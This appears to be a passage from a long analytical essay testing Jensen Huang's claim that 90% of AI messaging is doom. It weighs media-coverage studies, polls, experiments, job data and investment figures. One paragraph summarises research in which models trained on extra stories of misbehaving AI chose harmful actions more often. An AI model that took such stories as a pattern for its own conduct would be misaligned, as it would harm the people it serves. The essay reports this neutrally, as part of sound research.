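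Doom in the narrow sense played a small part in this coverage. "AI as an existential threat" was one of 16 storylines about AI that CARMA tracked month by month. Sanchis charts it without giving a figure, but it is not among the four most common, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and an AI arms race. The closest published figures are for the reasons for distrusting AI that appeared in the media. Systems operating "beyond meaningful human oversight" made up 13% of these, and job losses made up 20%. Both are shares of the discussion of distrust, so their shares of all coverage must be much smaller.

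One of CARMA's findings supports Huang. In 2025, loss of human oversight was the leading risk in coverage of AI, and cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it only in 2026. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* also reports that the media concentrated on an abstract loss of control while the public worried more about crime and false information. So when journalists wrote about danger in the year Huang was describing, they often chose the kind he calls science fiction. But they wrote much more about benefits than about danger, and the same article describes the overall story as one of building and deploying AI. AI's effects on business received almost ten times as much coverage as its effects on workers.

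Huang blamed chief executives for much of the gloom, but CARMA found that CEOs were the most positive group of commentators in both periods. They made up 43% of the leading commentators in 2025. Among individual AI leaders that year, Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage and Elon Musk 27%. Huang had 13%, about three times the 4% for Dario Amodei, the executive he was most likely complaining about.

That changed in the first half of 2026, when Amodei had 17% and Huang 10%. Sanchis attributes Anthropic's new prominence to its disputes with the US government over export controls and military AI, which made its long-standing message about safety newsworthy. The main exception to the cheerful tone around CEOs was layoffs, which came up in 11% of the coverage of CEOs and AI. Of the articles linking CEOs to layoffs, 52% were negative. Announcing job cuts and attributing them to AI may spread more gloom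 about employment than forecasting them.

CARMA's numbers deserve some caution. The company has a commercial interest in showing that reputations are shifting and that businesses need help, and the report includes eight recommendations for public relations staff. Its description of the study gives the number of articles and outlets but no coding rules or error rates. The report is also inconsistent in places. In its summary, CEOs make up almost half of all commentators in early 2026, but in its chart they make up 30%, with other senior executives making up another 25%. Even so, careless coding would not explain the gap between Huang's 90% and figures of 13% or 28%.

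Researchers who published their methods found a similar balance. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) rated 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies and found 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. The three journalists coded only headlines and subheadings, so they could have missed worries further down. An article about human extinction would rarely qualify for a study of Danish companies. The result is still relevant to Huang's argument because managers deciding whether to spend money on AI are more likely to read business coverage than essays about superintelligence. Trade publications, which many of them read for work, were more positive than the national press.

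### Whether the news has become more alarming

Three major US newspapers rarely mentioned doom in their coverage of AI shortly before ChatGPT appeared. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37%. The most common complaint, found in over half, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five articles mentioned mass unemployment, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity.

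The three newspapers differed considerably, with benefits dominating in 58% of the *Journal*'s articles but only 29% of the *Post*'s. Coverage varied even more with who was quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, but in just 12% of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. These are correlations, and journalists who are already sceptical may look for different people to interview. But they suggest that the industry had more influence over its coverage than Huang's description of a technology under attack implies.

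After that, the trend depends on what one measures. Paluch's master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (2026), used word-counting software to analyse 14,752 American articles. Their emotional tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, but their language about the future became more positive. Both could happen if journalists reported more of AI's present faults while writing more hopefully about its future. That would be close to the opposite of doom messaging, which is pessimistic about the future. However, such software cannot distinguish a warning about extinction from a complaint about a bad chatbot, and the thesis covers only articles containing the exact phrase "artificial intelligence".

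Writing about AI risk has increased sharply. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched ten years of the *Wall Street Journal* for articles containing both a term for AI and a word such as "risk", "fear" or "crisis". These articles rose from 0.31% of everything the newspaper published in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, about a 25-fold increase. The search is loose enough to include an article about a banking crisis that mentions a chatbot, and some of the growth must come from the word "AI" becoming more common.

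Shen then had software group the articles by topic and matched the topics to the seven headings of the MIT scheme. Privacy, misinformation, deliberate misuse and economic harm all received weight, but the heading that includes dangerous AI systems received none. The *Journal* did cover that subject, since one of the headlines Shen quotes is about a "Godfather of AI" who fears human extinction. But such articles were too few, or too similar in vocabulary to others, to form a distinct topic.

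This growth may explain why Huang's number felt right to him. If doom stayed at 3% of AI coverage while total coverage grew tenfold, there would be ten times as many articles about doom, and someone who follows AI news for a living would notice the increase.

### Research papers

Huang also complained about "PhDs", so research papers are relevant too, although nobody would expect 90% of them to be about catastrophe. AI safety, a much wider subject, accounts for less than 10% of papers at the main AI conferences, though its share has grown quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers among those accepted at a group of AI conferences in 2020, or 0.5%, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Papers on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Adding all of them to the safety papers brings the 2025 total to about one paper in eight.

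A separate count gives similar results. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to read all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model classified 4.2% of them as safety research, with the annual share rising from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The agreement is reassuring because the two studies could easily have defined "safety" differently.

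Estimates from other collections of papers vary more, for the same reason the news figures do. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported a Georgetown University estimate that safety made up 2% of AI research. That study covered the whole field, including the many papers that only apply AI to something else, and its data are now several years old. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12.5%. It covered only selected companies and universities, and only generative AI, the kind that has attracted the most concern.

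All these percentages greatly overstate the amount of doom, because most safety research is technical. According to *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a significant part of it is about safe reinforcement learning, or training a system by trial and error without letting it do damage. Other papers try to make models behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions, or to work out what is happening inside them. Technical papers like these usually describe a fault and a way to reduce it, even if fear of extinction led an author to choose the problem. Huang regards a model that works better as a safer model, so by that standard much of this research is the work he wants people to invest in.

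### What Huang could have meant

As a description of news coverage or research, the 90% figure is far too high. Existential risk appeared in about 3% of AI articles up to late 2024. Negative articles of every kind made up 13% of coverage in 2025, and positive ones outnumbered them by more than four to one. Even when articles that mention job losses or any other harm are included, the total is less than half of the articles collected. However, Huang was speaking off the cuff and probably did not mean the figure as a count of newspaper articles.

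He may have meant what officials hear from the PhDs and CEOs he complained about. News articles are a poor substitute for testimony and private meetings, where the mix could be quite different. Counting only certain speakers can bring the share close to 90%. In the study by Vicsek and colleagues, costs dominated in seven of the eight articles that quoted activists, and in 63% of those that quoted politicians or other government sources. But if "the messaging" means what worried people tell governments, the claim is nearly circular, since people who ask for a meeting to give a warning will mostly give warnings. A fair count would also include what officials hear from companies that want to sell or build AI, including Nvidia.

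The other charitable reading, that doom is what people notice and remember, has some support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings about extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public, but it describes the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as the most successful effort so far to capture public and media attention. It also notes that statements by authority figures warning of AI's risks received prominent coverage. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023, which found that comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate change were a common theme. Readers may remember an article like that longer than many articles about office software.

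Suppose a share *s* of articles is about doom, and each gets *k* times as much attention as any other article. Doom's share of all attention is then *ks* ÷ (*ks* + 1 − *s*), which equals 90% when *k* = 9(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*. With existential risk at 2.8% of articles, each one would need more than 300 times the attention of an ordinary article. If all the negative coverage of 2025 is counted as doom, each negative article would need 60 times the attention of the others. A few famous warnings may have received that much attention, but it is hard to believe that the average one did. Doom probably takes up a larger share of people's attention than of the news, perhaps several times larger, but that would still be far short of 90%.

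The figure may also have become less wrong since Huang gave it. CARMA's sample stops in June 2026, so it misses the wave of warnings in September. Coverage was already turning more negative before then, and a count for the autumn would very likely show more about extinction than any of the studies here. But the share of negative articles would have had to more than triple in a few months to reach 90%. Huang also made his claim in January, after a year of mostly favourable coverage.

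## What the warnings do to people: surveys and experiments

Warnings of AI doom could hurt the people who hear them even if they make up only a small part of the news. Huang did not say in January how this might happen. The warnings might frighten people without good reason, distract them from nearer dangers, or lead them into bad decisions about education and work. Surveys show what people fear, but researchers need experiments to find out whether the warnings cause that fear.

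### What Americans worry about

In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

Extinction is well down the list of Americans' worries about AI. In early April, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens how concerned they were about various possible effects of AI. The table shows some of the answers.

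| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading fake video and audio | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Less human creativity and drive | 50% | 78% |
| More dependence on technology | 49% | 77% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

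The margin of error for the whole sample was 3.8 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between extinction and everything else. Jobs ranked only eleventh of the fifteen ordinary harms on YouGov's list by the share of respondents who were very concerned. Creativity and dependence, the two items closest to a loss of skills, both ranked higher. The second-highest worry, about human oversight, could refer to an ordinary harm, such as a bank letting software decide who gets a loan, or to a mild form of the loss of control that doomers warn about.

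Many people who think extinction is likely do not treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may think that nothing can be done, and others may not have meant their answer very seriously. In March, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, the figure for AI was 45%. Since AI is a technology, the first figure should have been at least as high as the second. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that AI inspires much more dread than technology in general.

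Polls in September, after a burst of warnings from the industry, produced higher figures. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is easier to agree with than YouGov's statement, which was about AI ending the human race, so the two figures do not show a rise from 45% to 73%. Even so, more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted development slowed, not stopped. CBS published that poll on the same day as Huang's remark about a 0% chance of doom by 2030.

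### Whether the warnings caused the worry

A survey can show that people who have heard warnings are more worried, but not that the warnings worried them. People who are already worried may seek out warnings, or something else, such as a round of layoffs, could produce both the warnings and the worry.

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, by far the largest jump since Pew began asking in 2021. The open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction both appeared in the spring of 2023, so the timing fits Huang's account. But ChatGPT also came into wide use in those months, and people may have been reacting to the product.

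Later polling fits Huang's account less well. In April 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about AI ending the human race, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Three years later, the figures were 18% and 27%. In between came the one-sentence statement, Hinton's departure from Google, and a widely discussed book that predicted everyone's death. Either the warnings had already had their effect by April 2023, or they barely changed the overall level of concern.

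Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, the year Huang was describing, then rose to 39% in 2026. If 90% of the messaging in 2025 was about doom, it did little to turn Americans against AI that year.

Opinion has shifted more within political groups than overall. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Overall concern had probably risen since the spring, but not because everyone who heard the warnings became more afraid.

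Party politics may explain more of this. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that Democrats' confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026. Republicans' confidence rose from 45% to 56% over the same period, and the national figure barely moved. President Trump returned to office during that time and promoted AI enthusiastically. Republicans may have discounted the warnings because their party rejected them, while Democrats may have become more willing to believe bad things about an industry close to Trump.

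People also simplify what they hear. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024. They argue that people tend to fall back on ready-made ways of seeing AI, such as a choice between speeding it up and slowing it down, which makes nuanced positions hard to promote. Their study develops a theory and does not test what causes fear. If they are right, a listener may hear a 10% chance of catastrophe as a prediction of doom.

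Huang's complaint has better support on jobs. In YouGov's April survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, but 74% said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work or pay because of it. 46% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 28% who expected a negative effect on their own lives. Most people have not seen anyone lose a job to AI, so they must have got the idea somewhere else. Possible sources include forecasts like Amodei's, employers who blame AI for layoffs, and people's own experience of using a chatbot and noticing how much of their work it can do.

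Worry does not seem to be keeping many people away from AI, though Huang feared in May that it would. Quinnipiac's earlier poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), found that Americans were using AI more but thinking worse of it. According to Rutgers, 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it. Sanders (2026), reporting a Gallup poll of workers, writes that many who do not use AI prefer to work without it, object to it on ethical grounds, or worry about the privacy of their data. Ethical objections could include a fear of catastrophe, but the other two reasons have little to do with doom.

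### Experiments with headlines and a lecture

To test in an experiment whether a warning changes people's answers, researchers choose at random who sees it. This makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers then differ, the warning is the likely cause.

The largest such test of doom messaging is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style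 consistent across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

The doom headlines made AI seem slightly more dangerous. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a 10-point scale in the third study, the increase was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some differences by chance.

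The experiments mainly tested whether fear of extinction distracts people from more immediate dangers, and they found little evidence that it does. In the first study, doom headlines increased ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points out of 5, and the third study found no clear effect. Critics of the AI industry often say that the distraction is real and that it suits technology companies. Huang made a version of this argument in September, when he called existential fears a "distraction".

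One exception came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after adjustment. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been due to chance. Participants in every group still saw immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

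Evidence from an ordinary survey points the same way. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared AI becoming uncontrollable were also more concerned about misinformation. This is only a correlation, but if each person had a fixed amount of worry, we would expect the opposite.

Hoes and Gilardi tested only one way warnings could hurt people. They did not follow participants to see whether the effect lasted, or whether anyone used AI less, slept badly or changed career plans. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with months of podcasts and social media. Their results are strong evidence against the claim about distraction and suggest that a single encounter with doom messaging changes beliefs only slightly.

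Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied much stronger exposure to the warnings. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising objections and drawing out his argument, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain them.

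Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though more than 60% gave the same answer as before. The 15 newcomers, who knew only a little about the subject, changed their estimates most. Nine raised them, none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. People also became more confident in their answers, especially the newcomers.

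Everyone in the study heard the talk, so there was no control group. Soares was the speaker and an author of the study, and some listeners may have felt they should appear persuaded. The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, they gave AI about a 50% chance of ruining humanity, while AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median answer of 5%. Still, the result for newcomers is a reason to take Huang seriously. If an hour of argument can move an inexperienced listener's estimate by 12 points, doom messaging might affect the general public more than Hoes and Gilardi's study of headlines suggests. Whether that counts as damage depends on whether the new estimate is better than the old one, and polling the audience can't settle that.

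Warnings might also do harm in a way Huang did not mention. Developers train language models on text that includes stories about AI turning against people, and a model might learn to behave like the AI in those stories. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of documents. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small by current standards and the added documents were synthetic, so the study does not show how much harm ordinary warnings do. The results also suggest that developers could reduce any such harm by changing the training data, without anyone having to stop giving warnings.

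### Distress and violence

Some critics blame doom rhetoric for more serious harms than mistaken beliefs. In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an apparent threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. The group said it was committed to non-violence.

An incident like this shows that a person who feared AI may have become dangerous, but not that the warnings made them so. Someone already inclined to violence might have found another cause. YouGov's 18% who are very concerned about extinction would amount to tens of millions of American adults, and almost none of them have threatened anyone. Still, a message that pushed one listener in ten million towards violence would be serious, and no experiment with a few thousand participants could detect that effect. People who issue warnings so have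 good reason to condemn violence clearly, even though nobody has proved that their warnings cause it.

The evidence on distress is also limited. In YouGov's April survey, 23% of Americans chose "scared" as one of the words describing how they felt about advances in AI, while 54% chose "cautious". Adults under 30 were slightly less likely than average to say they were scared. The survey did not measure clinical anxiety or ask what had frightened people.

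### The radiologists

Huang is most specific about harm when he talks about careers. He thinks alarmism could put young people off college because, as Scribner reports, they would expect AI to leave them without job prospects. His favourite example of a bad forecast is Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

Huang explains what went wrong by distinguishing a job's tasks from its purpose. In the No Priors interview, he said that a radiologist's task is to study scans, but the job's purpose is to diagnose disease. When AI speeds up the task, doctors can order and examine more scans. The hospital then treats more patients, earns more money and hires more radiologists. He applied the same idea to lawyers, who read contracts to protect their clients, and to waiters, who take orders so that people can enjoy a meal. He said that he spends most of his day typing, and that automating the typing has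 only made him busier.

The argument depends on how much demand grows. If AI lets each radiologist read *r* times as many scans and demand for scans grows by a factor of *d*, the number of radiologists needed changes by a factor of *d* ÷ *r*. If demand doubles, hospitals need a third more radiologists when each reads 50% more scans, but 80% fewer when each reads ten times as many. Huang acknowledged this in general terms, saying that higher productivity would shrink the economy if there were no new problems to solve. He thinks there will always be plenty. That has been a good assumption for medical scans so far, but the distinction between task and purpose does not guarantee it for other jobs.

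Huang's account of radiology is broadly right. In September 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* magazine that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists were earning an average of $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic told the *New York Times* in 2025 that its radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, the year of Hinton's forecast. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

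Huang's claim also requires evidence that students listened, because a false forecast does no harm if everyone ignores it. In a survey of 484 British medical students published in 2020, Sit and colleagues found that 49% said AI made them less likely to consider a career in radiology. This is probably the best evidence that talk of AI replacing people can put them off useful work. The students may have heard the idea from many people besides Hinton, and their answers may not match what they later chose. The record number of American training places suggests that the profession did not collapse for lack of recruits. But when hospitals are short of radiologists, discouraging even a modest number of students harms patients.

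The radiology example supports a complaint about overconfident predictions of job loss, not one about warnings of catastrophe. A student could avoid radiology because of Hinton's forecast without thinking about human extinction.

### Young people and the job market

Young Americans have become much more pessimistic about AI, mostly since 2024. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade fell from 14% in 2025 to 5% in 2026.

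The timing is consistent with Huang's explanation. Amodei published his forecast about entry-level jobs in the spring of 2025. That April, 56% of Americans of all ages expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and by March 2026, 70% did (Quinnipiac University, 2026). But by then many young people were also finding it harder to get hired, which gave them another reason to worry.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers overall. The Banque de France, France's central bank, reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though it saw no clear fall in total employment. Neither result proves that AI is responsible, because other changes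 may have affected the same occupations. Together, they suggest that young people's fear of a difficult start to their careers comes from more than pessimists' warnings.

These findings partly support both Huang and Amodei. Huang is right that AI has not produced mass unemployment. But the trouble that has appeared is in entry-level office work, the subject of Amodei's forecast, though on a much smaller scale than he predicted.

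Huang's own distinction between a job's purpose and its tasks may help explain the pattern. On No Priors, he said that a software engineer's purpose is to solve problems and that coding is only a task. But he added that people whose purpose "literally is coding", because somebody else tells them what to write, might be replaced. Many junior employees are in roughly that position, carrying out tasks a senior colleague has defined and learning the larger purpose of the job by doing them. If AI takes over those tasks, experienced workers may do well while beginners struggle to gain experience.

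A warning about jobs could help or harm students depending on how precise it is. A student who is told that AI is making it harder to start out in certain occupations can look for a course that offers practical experience or choose a different field, while one who is told that half of all jobs are about to vanish may conclude that studying is pointless. Huang is right to worry about the second message, but the answer is a more accurate forecast. Telling students that predictions of job losses are "complete nonsense", as he did in July, would leave them badly prepared if the gap for young workers continues to grow.

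Employers hear these forecasts too, and their reaction may matter more than students'. A manager who expects AI to do a junior analyst's work within two years has a reason not to hire one now, even if the software is not yet good enough. If enough managers thought this way, the prediction would partly come true, and talk about AI would have harmed young people. That would fit Huang's argument well, but neither the Stanford nor the French figures can separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to the expectation of it.

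## Has fear kept money out of AI or AI safety?

If forecasts about jobs can make managers slower to hire, warnings of catastrophe might make investors slower to invest. The effect could differ by type of investment. Data centres can attract huge sums while small companies struggle to raise money, and both can be well funded while AI safety receives very little.

### Investment in AI as a whole

Companies and investors put $581.7 billion into AI businesses in 2025, 130% more than the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Private funding rounds made up $344.7 billion of that, and the rest was acquisitions, minority stakes and share offerings. The total excludes firms' internal spending on research or infrastructure, as Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) notes, so it leaves out most spending on data centres.

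*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, four of the biggest builders. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Adding it to the Stanford total would also count some money twice, because AI start-ups use investors' money to rent these same data centres.

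Later in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Huang answered worries about jobs by pointing to record venture capital for AI companies, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’* reports him calling 2025 the largest year ever for venture funding. It was the third largest, after 2021 and 2022, according to figures in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 2025* (2026). His Davos remarks don't contradict his earlier claim about doom messaging, because he also said that AI needed large further investments, and funding in a near-record year can still be lower than it would have been without the warnings.

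If the warnings deterred a fraction *f* of the money that would otherwise have been invested, and actual investment was *I*, the missing amount is *fI* ÷ (1 − *f*). With *f* at 5%, the loss in 2025 would be about $31 billion, based on the Stanford figure, even though investment more than doubled.

The best-known warnings, the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, appeared in the spring of 2023. If they badly frightened investors, investment in AI start-ups should have done worse around then than investment in other start-ups.

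| Year | Private investment in AI (Stanford HAI) | All venture funding (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145 billion | $753 billion |
| 2022 | $113 billion | $527 billion |
| 2023 | $104 billion | $368 billion |
| 2024 | $151 billion | $392 billion |
| 2025 | $345 billion | $512 billion |

Private investment in AI did fall in 2023, by 8%. But overall venture funding fell by 30%, and both had already dropped the year before, when interest rates were rising. The two columns come from different databases, and the first includes some private equity, so the comparison is rough. It also can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, which had come out a few months earlier and excited investors. Fear may have held some money back in 2023, but if so, enthusiasm easily outweighed it.

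Comparing regions gives Huang's claim slightly more support. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk more prominent in European coverage of AI's harms than in North American coverage, and private AI investment grew by 7% in Europe in 2025 and by 160% in the United States. But the difference in coverage is small. The United States also has deeper capital markets and most of the leading AI companies, which explain the gap in investment much better.

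Huang's own description of the market is a bigger problem for his claim. Later in the same No Priors interview, he said that everybody was "dying for capacity", that OpenAI's revenue would double if it had twice the computing power, and that the industry was power constrained. When buyers are already waiting for chips and electricity, another buyer can replace any who drops out because of fear. If demand were twice what suppliers could deliver, fear would have to remove half of it before anyone built less. Fear could still reduce investment in the longer run by discouraging suppliers from expanding, but the largest companies' spending plans show little sign of that.

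### The supposed dip in start-up funding

Start-up funding rose in late 2025, though some coverage of Huang's remarks said it had dipped. KPMG puts global venture funding at $138.1 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $125.6 billion in the third and the highest in 14 quarters. Funding for AI start-ups reached a record $83.2 billion, according to CB Insights' *AI of the tiger* (2026).

The number of deals did fall, which may explain the idea of a dip. CB Insights found fewer AI deals in that quarter than in any quarter of 2024, while rounds of $100 million or more took 79% of the year's AI funding. In the United States, half of all venture money in 2025 went to 0.05% of deals, according to GamesBeat's *U.S. Q4 VC investment results should renew optimism for 2026*.

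Fear does not easily explain why investors made fewer, larger bets. Warnings of catastrophe are mostly about the most capable models, and the companies that build those models received the most money. KPMG attributes the pattern to investors wanting proven businesses that the next AI start-up could not easily replace.

New companies also had no unusual trouble getting started. Stanford HAI counted 3,499 newly funded AI companies in 2025, 71% more than in 2024, and the number of AI funding rounds under $50 million rose from 2,951 to 4,464. CB Insights' deal count fell, but it covers a quarter rather than a year, and the two databases define an AI company differently. Both could be right if activity slowed late in a busy year.

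The pattern continued in 2026. Global venture funding reached $698.3 billion in the first nine months, about twice as much as a year earlier (Kommersant, *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд*, 2026), while the number of deals fell by 23%. AI companies received a record 82.7% of the American total (Dominguez, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, 2026).

International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), using data from the research firm Crunchbase, reports that venture funding fell 25% from the second quarter to the third, to $159 billion, and that AI's share slipped to 64%. The industry's burst of warnings in September, which Huang's supporters might blame for the drop, could have affected only a few large funding rounds, because these take weeks or months to negotiate and September is the last month of the quarter. A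 record 27 companies also raised $1 billion or more during the quarter. Figures for the rest of 2026 will be a better test of whether the warnings reduced funding.

### Who pays for safety, and why

Nobody publishes a reliable total for spending on AI safety, partly because companies usually don't report it separately and partly because they disagree about what counts. Safe Superintelligence, for example, is hard to classify because it aims to build an AI far more capable than people and make it safe at the same time. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024, and International Business Times reports that it raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The total for safety spending depends heavily on whether that money counts as funding for safety or for building superintelligence.

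The number of people working on AI safety is a little easier to estimate. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked in the field full-time, roughly 600 of them on technical research. He had put the number at about 400 in 2022. Such counts depend on which organisations the researcher knows about and probably miss some staff inside large companies.

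Philanthropic funding for AI safety is tiny compared with private investment in AI. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of the field, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. That is less than the average private AI investment that year, which was $66.5 million in Stanford HAI's data. Governments spend more, but not on the scale of the industry. The United Kingdom gave £100 million in initial funding to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute in 2023. US federal contracts and grants for AI, for any purpose, totaled about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, or 7% of American private investment in 2025 alone (Stanford HAI).

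People who fund AI safety have themselves cited the risk of catastrophe, which suggests that doom messaging has not scared this money away. Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in October 2014 and gave $10 million for safety research three months later. Holden Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, wrote in a 2016 essay that he was making AI a priority because of the risk of a global catastrophe. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction in the October 2023 speech announcing the AI Safety Institute.

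In these cases, money followed fear. People may give tidier reasons in public than they had in private, and a government that wanted to lead on AI had other motives for founding an institute. But it is hard to see why anyone would have funded research on losing control of AI without first believing it might happen.

Companies have been less dependable. In July 2023, OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the problem. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. The warning led to the promise, and competition for computing power inside the company seems a likelier explanation than fear for what went wrong afterwards.

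Warnings could still reduce funding for safety research by making the subject look disreputable. Amodei described something similar when he complained that sensational language had provoked a backlash. A government that associates safety with religion or science fiction may also be slower to fund it. The field's growth from 400 to 1,100 people suggests that the warnings attracted more support than they lost, at least until 2025, but nobody knows how large the field would be with calmer warnings.

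Huang would object that this is the wrong money to count, since he treats spending on reliability as spending on safety. Businesses have a commercial reason to spend on reliability, because customers pay for products that work. That spending may or may not also protect people from the worst dangers, but his claim about investment depends partly on whether the warnings drive those customers away.

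### Why businesses hesitate

In 2025, 88% of the organisations covered by Stanford HAI used AI, and 70% used generative AI in at least one business function. But adoption of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, remained below 10% in nearly every business function. Agents are closer to what doomers fear, so one might expect fear to slow their adoption most, but the low figures could just as easily reflect how new the products are.

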